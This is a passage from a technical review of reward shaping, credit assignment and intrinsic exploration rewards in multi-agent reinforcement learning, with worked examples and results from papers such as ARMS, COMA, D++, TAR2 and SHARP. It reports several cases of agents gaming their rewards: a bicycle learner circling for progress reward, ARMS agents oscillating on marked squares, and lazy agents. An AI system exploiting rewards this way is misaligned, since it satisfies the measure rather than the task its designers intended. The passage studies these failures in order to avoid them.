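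$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the two arrival times. The intermediate terms in the sum still cancel, even if the scores never stop changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a single agent in a maze, giving each state a new random score between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. The agent learned more slowly but still found the shortest route, which was 41 steps long. Unlike fixed potentials, changing potentials are not equivalent to a set of starting values, because starting values cannot reflect later changes.

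A hint stored in a replay buffer may contain scores that the designer has since revised. Bahrpeyma warns that updating only the arrival score breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both scores with the current potential restores the cancellation, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after every revision, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it adapts.

*Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied potential-based hints to neural networks with centralised training. It proved that if learning converges with the hints, it also converges without them, and tested the method on three particle-world tasks.

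### Good equilibria, bad equilibria and worthless ones

A poor potential function only slows a single learner's training, but it can make a team miss the good outcome altogether, because the hints change which equilibrium the agents reach.

Devlin and Kudenko showed this in 2011 with a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions, and they earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they differ. The agents were independent Q-learners, and each experiment ran 100 times.

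The agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time without hints and 100% of the time with potentials that rose along the path to a match. After 2,000 episodes, the agents with these potentials were already more likely to reach the best outcome than the agents without hints ever became. When the potentials rose towards a mismatch instead, the agents settled on the best outcome 0% of the time and took the safe route, probably because the hints led them into so many mismatches at first that the risky route looked bad.

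The theorem still held. The agents never settled on a mismatch, which had the highest score but isn't an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko then gave another group plain bonuses, which never had to be repaid, of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the start, the risky state and the mismatch. These agents learned to mismatch because the bonus exceeded the penalty by 20 points, which made mismatching the better choice.

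Even random hints can help. In a version of the game with a safe reward of 5, unshaped agents learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time. Agents with random, constantly changing potentials learned it more often because the hints disturbed their exploration. However, both games give a reward in every episode, so they test how agents choose between outcomes they have already encountered, not how agents search for a rare success.

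By the theorem, potential-based hints also preserve every equilibrium that earns nothing, including all 112 in the earlier game with three agents and 125 joint actions. The hints can't guide the search in that game either, because every joint action ends the episode immediately and so receives the same hint, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

Shaping needs intermediate states that the designer can score. For instance, if a lone grip holds until the next step, the potential can rise when the first robot grips, which gives that robot a bonus. If the second robot never grips, the first gains nothing overall, because a later drop in potential cancels the bonus. But the first robot may keep gripping for a while because its estimates don't yet include that loss, and this gives the second robot a chance to discover the joint grip.

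### Hints that the agents never repay

Many hand-written rewards are simply given for behaviour that looks useful. Suppose the designer of the crate task adds a reward of 0.1 whenever a robot moves a square closer, with no penalty for moving away. Two robots that deliver the crate in ten steps earn a discounted reward of about 1.7, including hints, while two that step forwards and backwards for 50 steps earn about 4.0.

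Randløv and Alstrøm documented this failure in 1998 with a learner that had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. As Bahrpeyma recounts, they rewarded it for progress, and it learned to collect that reward by riding in circles without reaching the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football robot whose accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs the reward for scoring. Novelty bonuses, discussed below with intrinsic rewards, aren't naturally potential-based either and can change the best policy in the same way.

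The hints in Overcooked also lack the guarantee. The cooks keep the 17 points for a three-ingredient soup whether or not they deliver it. Leaving finished soups on the counter would earn more points than delivering them if a delivery took more than about 1.2 times as long as making the next soup and the kitchen had room for them. This is unlikely in a cramped kitchen, where deliveries are short. But the hints go only to the cook who acts, so each cook gains by adding an ingredient before its partner can. A potential-based version would give the kitchen a score of 17 when a cook lifts out the soup and 0 after the delivery. Without discounting, that 17-point drop would reduce the reward for the delivery from 20 to 3.

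Google Research Football, a simulator for teams of players, has a more careful design called checkpoints. A team receives 0.1 the first time in an episode that it brings the ball into each of ten zones on the way to the opponents' goal. Since each zone is rewarded only once, running back and forth adds nothing. With $\gamma = 1$, this reward equals the change in a potential that is 0.1 times the number of zones reached, except that the potential doesn't return to 0 at the end of the match. A team that reaches the last zone and then loses the ball therefore keeps a total reward of 1, the same as for a goal.

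Fading the hints out during training, as one common Overcooked set-up does, restores the original task by the end but doesn't ensure that the agents have learned a good policy for it.

### Learning the hints by ranking attempts

Writing a good potential function takes knowledge of the task. In *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026), the agents instead learn a dense reward from the sparse one. The method alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents train on the current learned reward and store 16-step segments of their experience. In the second, the method draws pairs of these segments and trains a network to rank each pair by how much of the original reward the segments earned.

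The network gives a reward to each combination of an agent's observation and action. Let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the discounted total over segment $\tau$. The network's probability that segment $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_k$ is

$$P_\theta(\tau_j \succ \tau_k) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_k)}}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P_\theta(\text{better segment} \succ \text{worse segment})$$

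(The paper's formula has the two segments the wrong way round.) All agents share one reward network, so they all add to its training data. The learned reward replaces the original instead of being added to it, so the theorem about potentials doesn't apply.

Abboud and Gal prove a different result. They call two reward functions total-order equivalent if both rank every pair of trajectories in the same order. If the environment is deterministic and the partners' policies are fixed, each policy of the remaining agent produces one trajectory, so the policy with the best trajectory is the same under both rewards. Best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria.

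The assumption of deterministic dynamics is essential because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a safe action earns 1, while a gamble earns 3 or 0 with equal probability, averaging 1.5. If the rewards 0, 1 and 3 are replaced with 0, 1 and 1.1, their order stays the same, but the gamble now averages 0.55 and the safe action looks better.

A partner that acts at random has the same effect as a random environment, and the agents in the experiments used IPPO and MAPPO to learn random policies. The network also learns the order only approximately, from short segments and one agent's view. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

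### The path-finding tests and the oscillation failure

In the experiments, agents moved on a 20-by-20 grid in which obstacles filled 30% of the squares. Each agent had to reach a goal without colliding with others and then received a new goal. A planner computed a path for each agent and marked it in the agent's observations. The original reward was 0.01 for each step onto a marked square. To make it sparser, Abboud and Gal accumulated it and delivered it every 10, 20 or 30 steps. They compared ARMS against no shaping and against shaping with a potential based on Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus columns between agent and goal.

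The table shows results for IPPO with a delay of 20 steps. The reward columns give the total original reward at the end of training, averaged over ten seeds. The last two columns give the whole team's goals per 256-step episode, converted from the reported goal rates. The first of these uses the same exploration setting as the reward columns, and the second uses a higher one.

| Agents | Reward, no shaping | Reward, Manhattan potential | Reward, ARMS | Goals, ARMS, low exploration | Goals, ARMS, high exploration |
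|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 2.6 | 30.2 |

When rewards were delayed, agents trained with ARMS earned far more reward at every team size than agents trained with the Manhattan potential or no shaping. The relative gap grew with the delay. With 16 agents and a delay of 10 steps, ARMS agents earned 2,249, compared with about 1,600 for either alternative. With a delay of 30 steps, they earned 1,800, compared with 905 for the Manhattan potential and 763 for no shaping. ARMS had no advantage when the original reward arrived at every step.

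But in the runs that produced these rewards, the ARMS agents reached almost no goals. They had learned to step off a marked square and back onto it, which earns the original reward half the time. This is the pacing problem from the crate example, and it comes from the hand-written reward that ARMS was learning to imitate. Abboud and Gal add that the two phases can reinforce this behaviour, because agents that repeat the same few movements give the reward network little else to rank, and the network then rewards those movements.

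To fix this, they raised the exploration coefficient, which keeps the policies more random, from 0.023 to 0.35. Teams of 8 and 32 agents then reached about one goal per agent in each episode, and a team of 16 reached about one for every two agents. Results varied widely between runs, and with MAPPO the team of eight barely improved. ARMS still earned more reward than the other methods at the higher setting. On 50 new maps, its 32-agent teams had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 with the Manhattan potential and 7.8 without shaping. Abboud and Gal write that ARMS agents complete tasks more often than the baseline, but they give goal counts only for ARMS.

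The Manhattan potential was a weak baseline on this map. It ignores obstacles, so an agent that has to walk around a wall loses potential while taking the correct route. A potential based on the number of squares left on the planned path would have been a stronger baseline, and the planner had already computed that path.

The rewards in these tests were also delayed rather than rare. Any agent that moved along its path received some reward at the next delivery, so nearly every agent had good and bad segments to compare. With a delay of 20 steps, about 80% of 16-step segments include a delivery.

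But if a team succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.2% of its pairs contain one success and one failure. All other pairs tie, so the network can't learn from them which actions lead to success. ARMS can spread a reward over the steps that earned it only after the team has found the reward.

### Preferences, language models and vision models

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) also uses comparisons, for teams that receive their reward only at the end of a trajectory. According to Abboud and Gal, the method turns final outcomes into preferences between trajectories, learns an implicit reward from them, and divides that reward among the agents by value decomposition. Like ARMS, it depends on differences between outcomes, so it has no preferences to learn from when all of a team's attempts fail.

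Preferences from another source can avoid this limit, because a person or a language model can judge that one failure came closer to success than another. *DPM* uses language models to compare whole trajectories and the contributions of individual agents. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) used preferences from hand-written rules and from language models to train teams on stored data. It outperformed earlier methods in StarCraft combat and on simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. Because the teams learned from stored data, they did not have to explore until they succeeded.

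A model can also supply the potential function itself. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a full football team in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They drew each game state as an image and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure the similarity between the image and an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". They used this similarity as the potential and set it to 0 at the end of the episode. Every 50 rounds of training, a larger vision-language model processed a replay and selected the next instruction from a prepared list.

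Eleven learning agents played against eleven scripted opponents in episodes of up to 3,000 steps, and only goals earned a reward. After about 28 million steps against the harder opponents, the shaped team won clearly more often than teams trained with MAPPO, IPPO or HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO. It also did better than a team whose potential came from real match data on how dangerous each pitch position is. Against easier opponents, it learned more slowly than most of the other teams but ended with the highest win rate.

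Of the team tests of potential-based shaping described here, this is the most demanding, but the teams trained without shaping also learned to score. They did so by letting one player dribble towards the goal while the others wandered off, and then stopped improving. The hints helped the team get past this mediocre strategy.

The hints also changed the team's style of play. With one fixed instruction throughout, a team told to attack took many shots, and one told to dribble kept the ball with many accurate passes. By the theorem, hints leave the equilibria unchanged, so training must have led the teams to different strategies, as in Devlin and Kudenko's small game.

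Müller and Kudenko show a vision-language model pairs of images and ask which is closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers and use its output as the potential, which is at most 0.9 when the goal reward is 1. They argue that a small, cheap model is enough, because wrong answers can slow learning but can't make a worse policy optimal. They tested the method only on single robots. Wrong answers may do more harm in a team, since misleading potentials kept Devlin and Kudenko's agents from reaching the best outcome at all.

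## Dividing the credit for a shared reward

Even after a team succeeds, a shared reward does not identify which agents' actions earned it, or at which steps. This is the credit assignment problem. In an early paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Tumer calls the division of credit among agents structural credit assignment and relates it to the better-known problem of dividing credit over time.

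### How partners drown out an agent's own effect

Suppose an agent compares two actions, one of which adds $\Delta$ more to the team's reward than the other. Each of its $N-1$ partners also adds a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the rest. If the agent tries each action $n$ times, the difference between its two averages has variance $2(N-1)\sigma^2/n$. For $\Delta$ to be twice the standard error, the agent needs about

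$$n \approx \frac{8(N-1)\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

tries of each action. With $\Delta = \sigma$, that is 8 tries with one partner, 72 with nine partners and 792 with 99, so the number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. This assumes that the agents' contributions simply add up. When the team earns a reward only if everyone is right, $\Delta$ also shrinks as the team grows, because an agent's right action makes a difference only when all its partners are right too.

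A shared reward can also produce a lazy agent, which learns to do nothing because others earn its reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), which introduced VDN, named the problem. For example, a warehouse robot might deliver ten shelves per episode while its untrained partner stands still. If the partner wanders, it delivers 0.2 shelves on average but blocks the aisles, which cuts the first robot's deliveries to 9. The shared reward is therefore 10 when the partner stands still and 9.2 when it wanders, so the partner learns to stand still, although two trained robots might deliver 18. LAIES and Influence Scope of Agents, covered in the next section, tackle laziness through the effect each agent has on its surroundings.

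### Subtracting what the team would have earned anyway

A difference reward compares the team's score with the score it would have had without one agent's contribution:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i} \cup c_i)$$

Here $G$ is the team's score, $z$ describes what all the agents did, and $c_i$ is a default action, often doing nothing, that replaces agent $i$'s own. If a team of robots delivers five shelves but only three in a rerun without robot 1, robot 1 gets 2. A robot that stood idle gets 0. A robot that blocked an aisle gets −1 if the team would have delivered six shelves without it.

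The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so any action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's score. When the team's score is the sum of the agents' contributions, the partners' noise appears in both terms and cancels, so the agent no longer needs more samples in a larger team. But the ranking of its actions by average reward stays the same. The wandering robot still averages −0.8, compared with 0 for standing still, but it can now distinguish the episodes in which it helped from those in which it got in the way.

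Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out the practical costs. Difference rewards usually require a simulator, with a separate counterfactual run for every agent, and it is often unclear which default action to use. Their method, COMA, replaces the extra runs with a central critic that estimates the value of any joint action. Agent $i$'s advantage is

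$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big),$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions. The sum, called a counterfactual baseline, is the value the agent would expect from its own current policy if its partners' actions stayed fixed.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 grip the crate together while robot 3 turns left in a far corner. The critic's value estimate is 0.9 when both grip and 0.4 otherwise, and robots 1 and 2 each grip with probability 0.2. The baseline for robot 1 is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, so its grip has an advantage of 0.4, as does robot 2's. Robot 3 gets 0, because the value is 0.9 whatever it does. MAA2C would instead subtract the state's average value, 0.42, from 0.9 and credit all three robots with about 0.48. Robot 3's undeserved credit averages out over many samples, but it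 makes learning noisier.

COMA's critic takes the partners' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions, so computing the baseline takes little computation. With ten agents and five actions each, the critic has five outputs instead of nearly 10 million. In StarCraft battles where agents could see only a small area, COMA performed significantly better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole state.

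COMA's baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, and Foerster and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy. Each actor still follows an average over its partners' current behaviour, so the trap in the climbing game remains. COMA also has to learn its critic from experience, and a critic trained only on zero rewards gives it no basis for comparing actions. In Dr.Reinforce, Oliehoek, Savani and their co-authors (2020) avoid learning that critic by computing difference rewards directly from a known reward function.

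### When removing one agent changes nothing

Difference rewards give an agent no credit when a task needs several agents and too few have arrived. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of a large table that takes at least three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it alone is doing the right thing, but the team scores 0 with or without that agent, so the agent's difference reward is 0.

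Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, restored a signal by adding imagined partners instead of removing a real one. The reward for agent $i$ with $n$ imagined copies of itself is

$$D_{++}(i,n) = \frac{G(z \text{ with } n \text{ copies of } i) - G(z)}{n}$$

The copies stand where the agent stands and do what it does. Dividing by $n$ gives a larger reward when fewer partners are missing. The method tries one copy, then two, and so on until the reward rises above zero. It also computes the ordinary difference reward and uses whichever is larger, because imagined partners add nothing once enough real ones are present. For a table that takes three agents and earns 1, each agent at the table gets:

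| Agents lifting | Team score | Difference reward | D++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If three agents each choose at random among five actions, they all lift together once in 125 attempts. D++ rewards each agent whenever it tries lifting by itself, which happens once in five attempts.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ on simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest. Twelve rovers shared an area with ten points, and an observation counted only if three rovers, or six in a harder version, made it together. An evolutionary algorithm trained the rovers' neural networks, using either D++, difference rewards or the team's score as its measure of fitness. Rovers trained with D++ performed best.

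The imagined partners can also remove an agent's incentive to help the team. Suppose four agents have two such tables and two agents stand at each. Every agent gets a D++ reward of 1, although the team scores 0. If one agent walks to the other table, it completes a group of three there, but its own reward is still 1, so it has no reason to move. Potential-based shaping avoids rewards that agents can keep without completing the task.

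Copies of the agent are also the wrong partners in a mixed team. If a point needs one rover of each of three types, adding copies of one type won't meet the requirement. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, had each agent learn which types of partner to imagine by tracking how often each type had produced a reward. In a test with ten rovers and 18 points that each needed three observers, this did over 40% better than imagining types at random. It still worked with up to 15 types.

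Difference rewards, COMA and the methods below make clearer a learning signal that the team already receives, but D++ can provide a signal before the first success. It evaluates the reward function on situations that have never happened, so it needs a simulator or a model of the reward.

Learning such a model from experience brings back the original problem, because the data contain no successes until the agents have coordinated. *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* (Dixit, Airiau and Tumer, 2020) uses a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. It initially predicts a reward of 0 everywhere, with high uncertainty. The method places hypothetical partners near a point of interest and adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted reward, which favors joint actions the agents haven't tried. This performed about as well as D++ with the true reward function, and it beat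 a neural-network model when each point needed three rovers. Before the first success, however, the uncertainty bonus measures only unfamiliarity, so it is a form of intrinsic reward. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) continues this line of work on sparse rover tasks and reports its clearest gains when there is only one point to find.

### Spreading a late reward over steps and agents

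If the team receives its whole reward at the end of an episode, the learner must also divide the credit among the time steps. Reward redistribution trains a network to predict how much each step contributed, so that the predictions add up to the final reward. The agents then use these predictions as their rewards.

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) built such a network, called AREL, in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It uses two kinds of attention, a mechanism that learns which inputs to weight most. One relates each agent's observation to its earlier observations, and the other relates the agents to one another at the same step. AREL then predicts one reward per step for the whole team. The prediction stays the same if two identical agents swap places, so AREL needs less data. For example, if a door opens when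 agents press two buttons together, it doesn't matter which agent is at which button.

Xiao and colleagues tested AREL on three particle-world tasks and three StarCraft battles in which the team received its summed reward at the end of each episode. Agents trained with AREL earned higher rewards in the particle worlds and won more battles than agents trained with three earlier redistribution methods.

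TAR2, from Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, also divides the reward among agents. Agent $i$ receives at step $t$

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_{t}\; R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the final reward of episode $\tau$. The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. If the final reward is 10, a step has a time weight of 0.3 and the two agents have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, they receive 2.25 and 0.75 for that step. The network sees how the episode ended, so it can judge an early action in the light of the outcome. It also learns to predict the agents' actions, which steadies its training.

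With MAPPO as the learner, TAR2 earned higher rewards than AREL, STAS (a related method) and an even split in all three football tasks and all three battles in SMACLite, a lightweight version of SMAC. The even split stopped improving early, and AREL's performance collapsed in one football task. In football, TAR2 matched or beat agents that received the original rewards at every step. Kapoor and colleagues report average rewards instead of win rates, so the results don't show how many more matches the teams won.

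They also claim that TAR2 preserves the optimal policies, as potential-based shaping does. But potential-based shaping terms cancel over an episode, while TAR2's shares add up to the final reward, and an agent's part of that total can depend on how it behaves. Suppose an agent's shares come to 80% of a team reward of 8 in one episode and 30% of a team reward of 10 in another. It receives 6.4 in the first and 3 in the second, so it would prefer the first, which is worse for the team. Adding the team's reward to each agent's share doesn't fix this, since the totals are then 14.4 and 13. The guarantee would hold if each agent's fraction of the final reward were the same in every episode, but learned weights don't ensure this.

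The TAR2 experiments delivered the usual frequent rewards at the end of each episode, so the rewards were delayed but not rare. When the episode's reward $R(\tau)$ is 0, every share of it is 0, whatever the weights. A team that has never scored therefore gets no more from TAR2 than from the original reward.

### Credit in teams of language models

Only four of the 56 core credit-assignment methods for language models that Zhang found up to July 2026 were for multiple agents. The most direct approach is again to remove an agent and compare the results. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) takes this approach because it needs only a few extra evaluations per task.

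SHARP, which *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced, trains a planner that splits a question into subtasks and workers that carry them out with a web browser or a Python interpreter. One language model plays all the roles. SHARP takes its name from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an agent's contribution over all possible smaller teams:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|\mathcal{N}|-|S|-1)!}{|\mathcal{N}|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

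Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the full team and $v(S)$ is the score of the smaller team $S$. The values always add up to the full team's score, but with ten agents the exact calculation involves 1,024 teams. SHARP evaluates only the removal of one worker from the full team:

$$\text{credit}_i = R(\tau) - R(\tau \text{ without } i)$$

This is a difference reward, and it doesn't always equal the Shapley value. If either of two workers could have found the answer alone, the Shapley value gives each of them 0.5, whereas SHARP gives both 0. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0. Each agent's total reward also includes the team's result and a small bonus for valid tool calls. GRPO then compares these totals across eight attempts at the same question.

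In one example, the team had to find a population share for 1931. The browsing worker found the correct figure of 92%. Without that worker's answer, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker earned a credit of 1. Another example shows that the credit can be wrong when the checker is wrong. The team was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781 and answered, with a worker's help, that no formal parties existed yet. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic–Republican". The paper lists this worker as harmful, although its answer was more historically accurate.

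The next table compares SHARP with a single agent trained by GRPO and with MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on the shared result alone. All three use Qwen3-8B, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Single agent | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions needing several facts) | 45.93 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text (tasks for a general assistant) | 27.97 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
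| WebWalkerQA (searching through websites) | 7.47 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES (finding and combining facts) | 30.20 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 27.89 | 30.81 | 32.56 |

*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports average gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. These are relative gains over the mean of several baselines, some of them untrained. The gain over MATPO, the strongest baseline, is 1.75 percentage points, or about 6%. The largest improvement came on MuSiQue, the only benchmark with training questions, where it amounts to seven or eight of the 200 test questions.

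Computing credit for every worker nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question. Even after training, only 13% of workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The rest had zero credit because removing any one of them did not change the result.

When every attempt in a group fails, the shared result gives GRPO nothing to compare. SHARP's credit adds information only if removing a worker turns one of those failures into a success, in which case that worker gets −1. If the team fails with or without each worker, every credit is 0. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) treats failures separately for this reason, using Shapley values only for successes. For failures, it proposes locating the first error and favouring later messages that try to repair it. This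 requires a judge that can recognise errors, and Yang and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

Removal has another problem with language models. Zhang proves that when something outside the text affects the result, such as the hidden state of a website, it may be impossible to tell from the recorded conversation even whether an action helped or harmed. A fair comparison therefore has to restart both versions from the same environment state, not just the same text.

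In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) express credit in words instead of numbers. A language model reads the record of a whole attempt and describes how each agent's actions helped or hurt the result. Other model calls turn these comments into suggested changes, combine the suggestions from several attempts and rewrite the agent's instructions, leaving the models' weights unchanged.

After five rounds, LangMARL had the best score in every test. On the Overcooked layout where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, its mean reward was 148.9, compared with 138.5 for Reflexion, the best method without individual credit. With 20 agents moving a ball in Pistonball, it scored 22.9, compared with 14.3 for the next best method. The gains on language tasks were smaller: 60.2% versus 59.1% on HotPotQA (question answering), 56.0% versus 53.8% on MATH (mathematics), and 73.2% versus 70.1% on HumanEval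 (programming). Removing individual credit from LangMARL lowered its performance in both games.

In all of these tests, the agents received some reward from the start. Pistonball rewards the ball's progress at every step. Overcooked rewarded only delivered soups, but agents with fixed instructions already averaged between 40 and 227 points, depending on the layout. A language-model critic could in principle use its prior knowledge of the task to explain what went wrong in a failed attempt, even before the team has ever succeeded. This would be most useful in long tasks such as software development, where Yao and colleagues say the method is mainly limited by sparse rewards and errors that build up over hundreds of steps.

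## Intrinsic rewards for exploring as a team

Most credit-assignment methods have nothing to divide until the team has earned something. An intrinsic reward is a reward that the learning system generates for itself, for instance when an agent reaches an unfamiliar state, so it gives agents something to learn from in their very first episode. Each agent trains on

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \lambda\, i_t,$$

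where $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, or bonus, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The bonus leads agents to the task reward only if unfamiliar states lie on the way there. It also has to fade, or the agents may go on collecting it instead of doing the task. And a designer who decides which features count as unfamiliar can give away part of the solution, which makes a method look more general than it is.

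### Counts and prediction errors

The classic bonus for a state $s$ that an agent has visited $N(s)$ times is

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* that this bonus has theoretical guarantees when there are few states, but that an agent in a large environment rarely sees the same state twice. Some methods therefore use a hash function to sort similar states into bins and count visits to each bin, so the bonus depends on which states share a bin.

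Another approach trains a network to predict the agent's next observation and uses the squared prediction error as the bonus. The error shrinks as the agent gains experience in a region, but random events stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. A partner's movements also look random to a robot without access to its partner's policy, so the robot could keep earning the bonus by watching its partner.

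Random network distillation (RND) avoids predicting the future. One network, $\phi_{\text{fixed}}$, has random weights that never change and turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, $\phi_{\text{train}}$, learns to reproduce those numbers, and the bonus is its error:

$$i_t = \lVert \phi_{\text{fixed}}(o_t) - \phi_{\text{train}}(o_t) \rVert$$

The error is small for observations like those the second network has trained on, so a random event stops earning a bonus once the agent has seen its possible outcomes often enough. A refinement called NovelD rewards only a rise in novelty from one step to the next, which directs the agent towards the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar observations.

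Researchers developed these bonuses for single agents, and using them in a team can hurt performance. Chen and colleagues tested them in their door-and-switch mazes, where a quick success earns a reward of almost 2 and nothing else is rewarded. On the smallest map, MAPPO scored 0.80 without a bonus, 0.24 with RND and 1.32 with NovelD.

### Whose novelty to reward

In Pass, a task that Liu and colleagues used, two agents start in the same room of a 30-by-30 grid. The door to the second room stays open only while an agent stands on one of two switches, one in each room. The team earns a reward only when both agents have reached the second room. One agent therefore has to hold the door open while its partner walks through and steps on the other switch.

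Suppose each agent counts only its own visits. After agent 1 has searched the first room, agent 2's counts for the same squares are still zero, so agent 2 earns the full bonus for searching them again. An agent that waits on the switch sees nothing new, and its bonus shrinks with every step, even though its partner needs it to stay.

Counting both agents' positions together makes "agent 1 on the switch, agent 2 in the doorway" a new state. But if we ignore the walls, 900 squares give 810,000 combinations of positions for two agents and 656 billion for four. Both agents also receive the same bonus, so an idle agent receives as much as a partner that explores.

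Having so many states keeps the bonus from fading. Suppose the agents have spread a million steps evenly over the grid. With separate counts, each square has about 1,100 visits, and an agent earns a total bonus of 1.5 in a 50-step episode. With joint counts, each pair of positions has about 1.2 visits, and the total bonus is 45. If the task reward is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, an agent with joint counts still earns far more by wandering than by finishing the task.

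Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed several compromises in which agents keep separate records but compare them. Let $f_j(o_i)$ be how novel agent $j$ would find agent $i$'s observation. One option is to reward agent $i$ with

$$i_i = \min_j f_j(o_i),$$

so that it earns little for places any teammate knows well. This suits a search for missing people, where agents should spread out. Another option, "covering", rewards an agent only in places that are more novel to it than to the average teammate. "Burrowing" does the opposite, which keeps an agent going deeper into a region until it reaches a dead end. All of these require the agents to have the same kind of observations.

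The best intrinsic reward differed between tasks, so Iqbal and Sha used one replay buffer to train policies for each intrinsic reward, along with a controller that learned which policies to use. This matched or beat the best single intrinsic reward without needing more experience. But the controller learns from task rewards, so it can't choose well until the team has earned some.

Delos Reyes and colleagues instead used the sum of two prediction errors as the intrinsic reward, one for the agent's own next observation and one for the whole team's. The first gives each agent its own signal, and the second rewards unfamiliar combinations of observations. In two navigation tasks with sparse rewards, the sum helped more than the alternatives they tested.

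Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL*, rewarded pursuers for observations unlike their earlier ones in the same episode. They trained each variant 15 times for 200,000 steps. Sharing one novelty record, so that an observation lost its novelty for everyone once one pursuer had seen it, worked no better than keeping separate records. Pooling the pursuers' experience in one replay buffer helped more. But a single pursuer could earn the task's reward for everyone by tagging the target, so the task hardly required joint exploration.

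### One agent's share of the team's novelty

*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* applies the idea behind difference rewards to exploration. It compares agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ with its observation one step earlier, $\tilde o_i$, which represents what it would have seen had it done nothing:

$$c_i = \log p(o_i \mid o_{-i}) - \log p(\tilde o_i \mid o_{-i})$$

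Here $o_{-i}$ denotes the partners' observations. To estimate the two terms, the method first compresses each observation into four numbers with a fixed random network. It then counts how many of the agent's stored observations lie near $o_i$ and how many near $\tilde o_i$. The partners affect the result through the search radius, which depends on how densely the team's past joint observations fill that region.

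In practice, the method gives larger rewards for moving to less familiar observations, although the paper describes it as favouring observations that fit the team's behaviour. The score $c_i$ is higher when the new observation is more familiar than the old one, but the algorithm reverses the sign and rewards the agent with $\ln(1+e^{-c_i})$, capped at 5. The agent gets 1.92 if the new observation has 3 neighbours and the old one has 20, and 0.16 if the numbers are swapped. An agent whose observation doesn't change gets $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ at every step, so the bonus never fades to zero.

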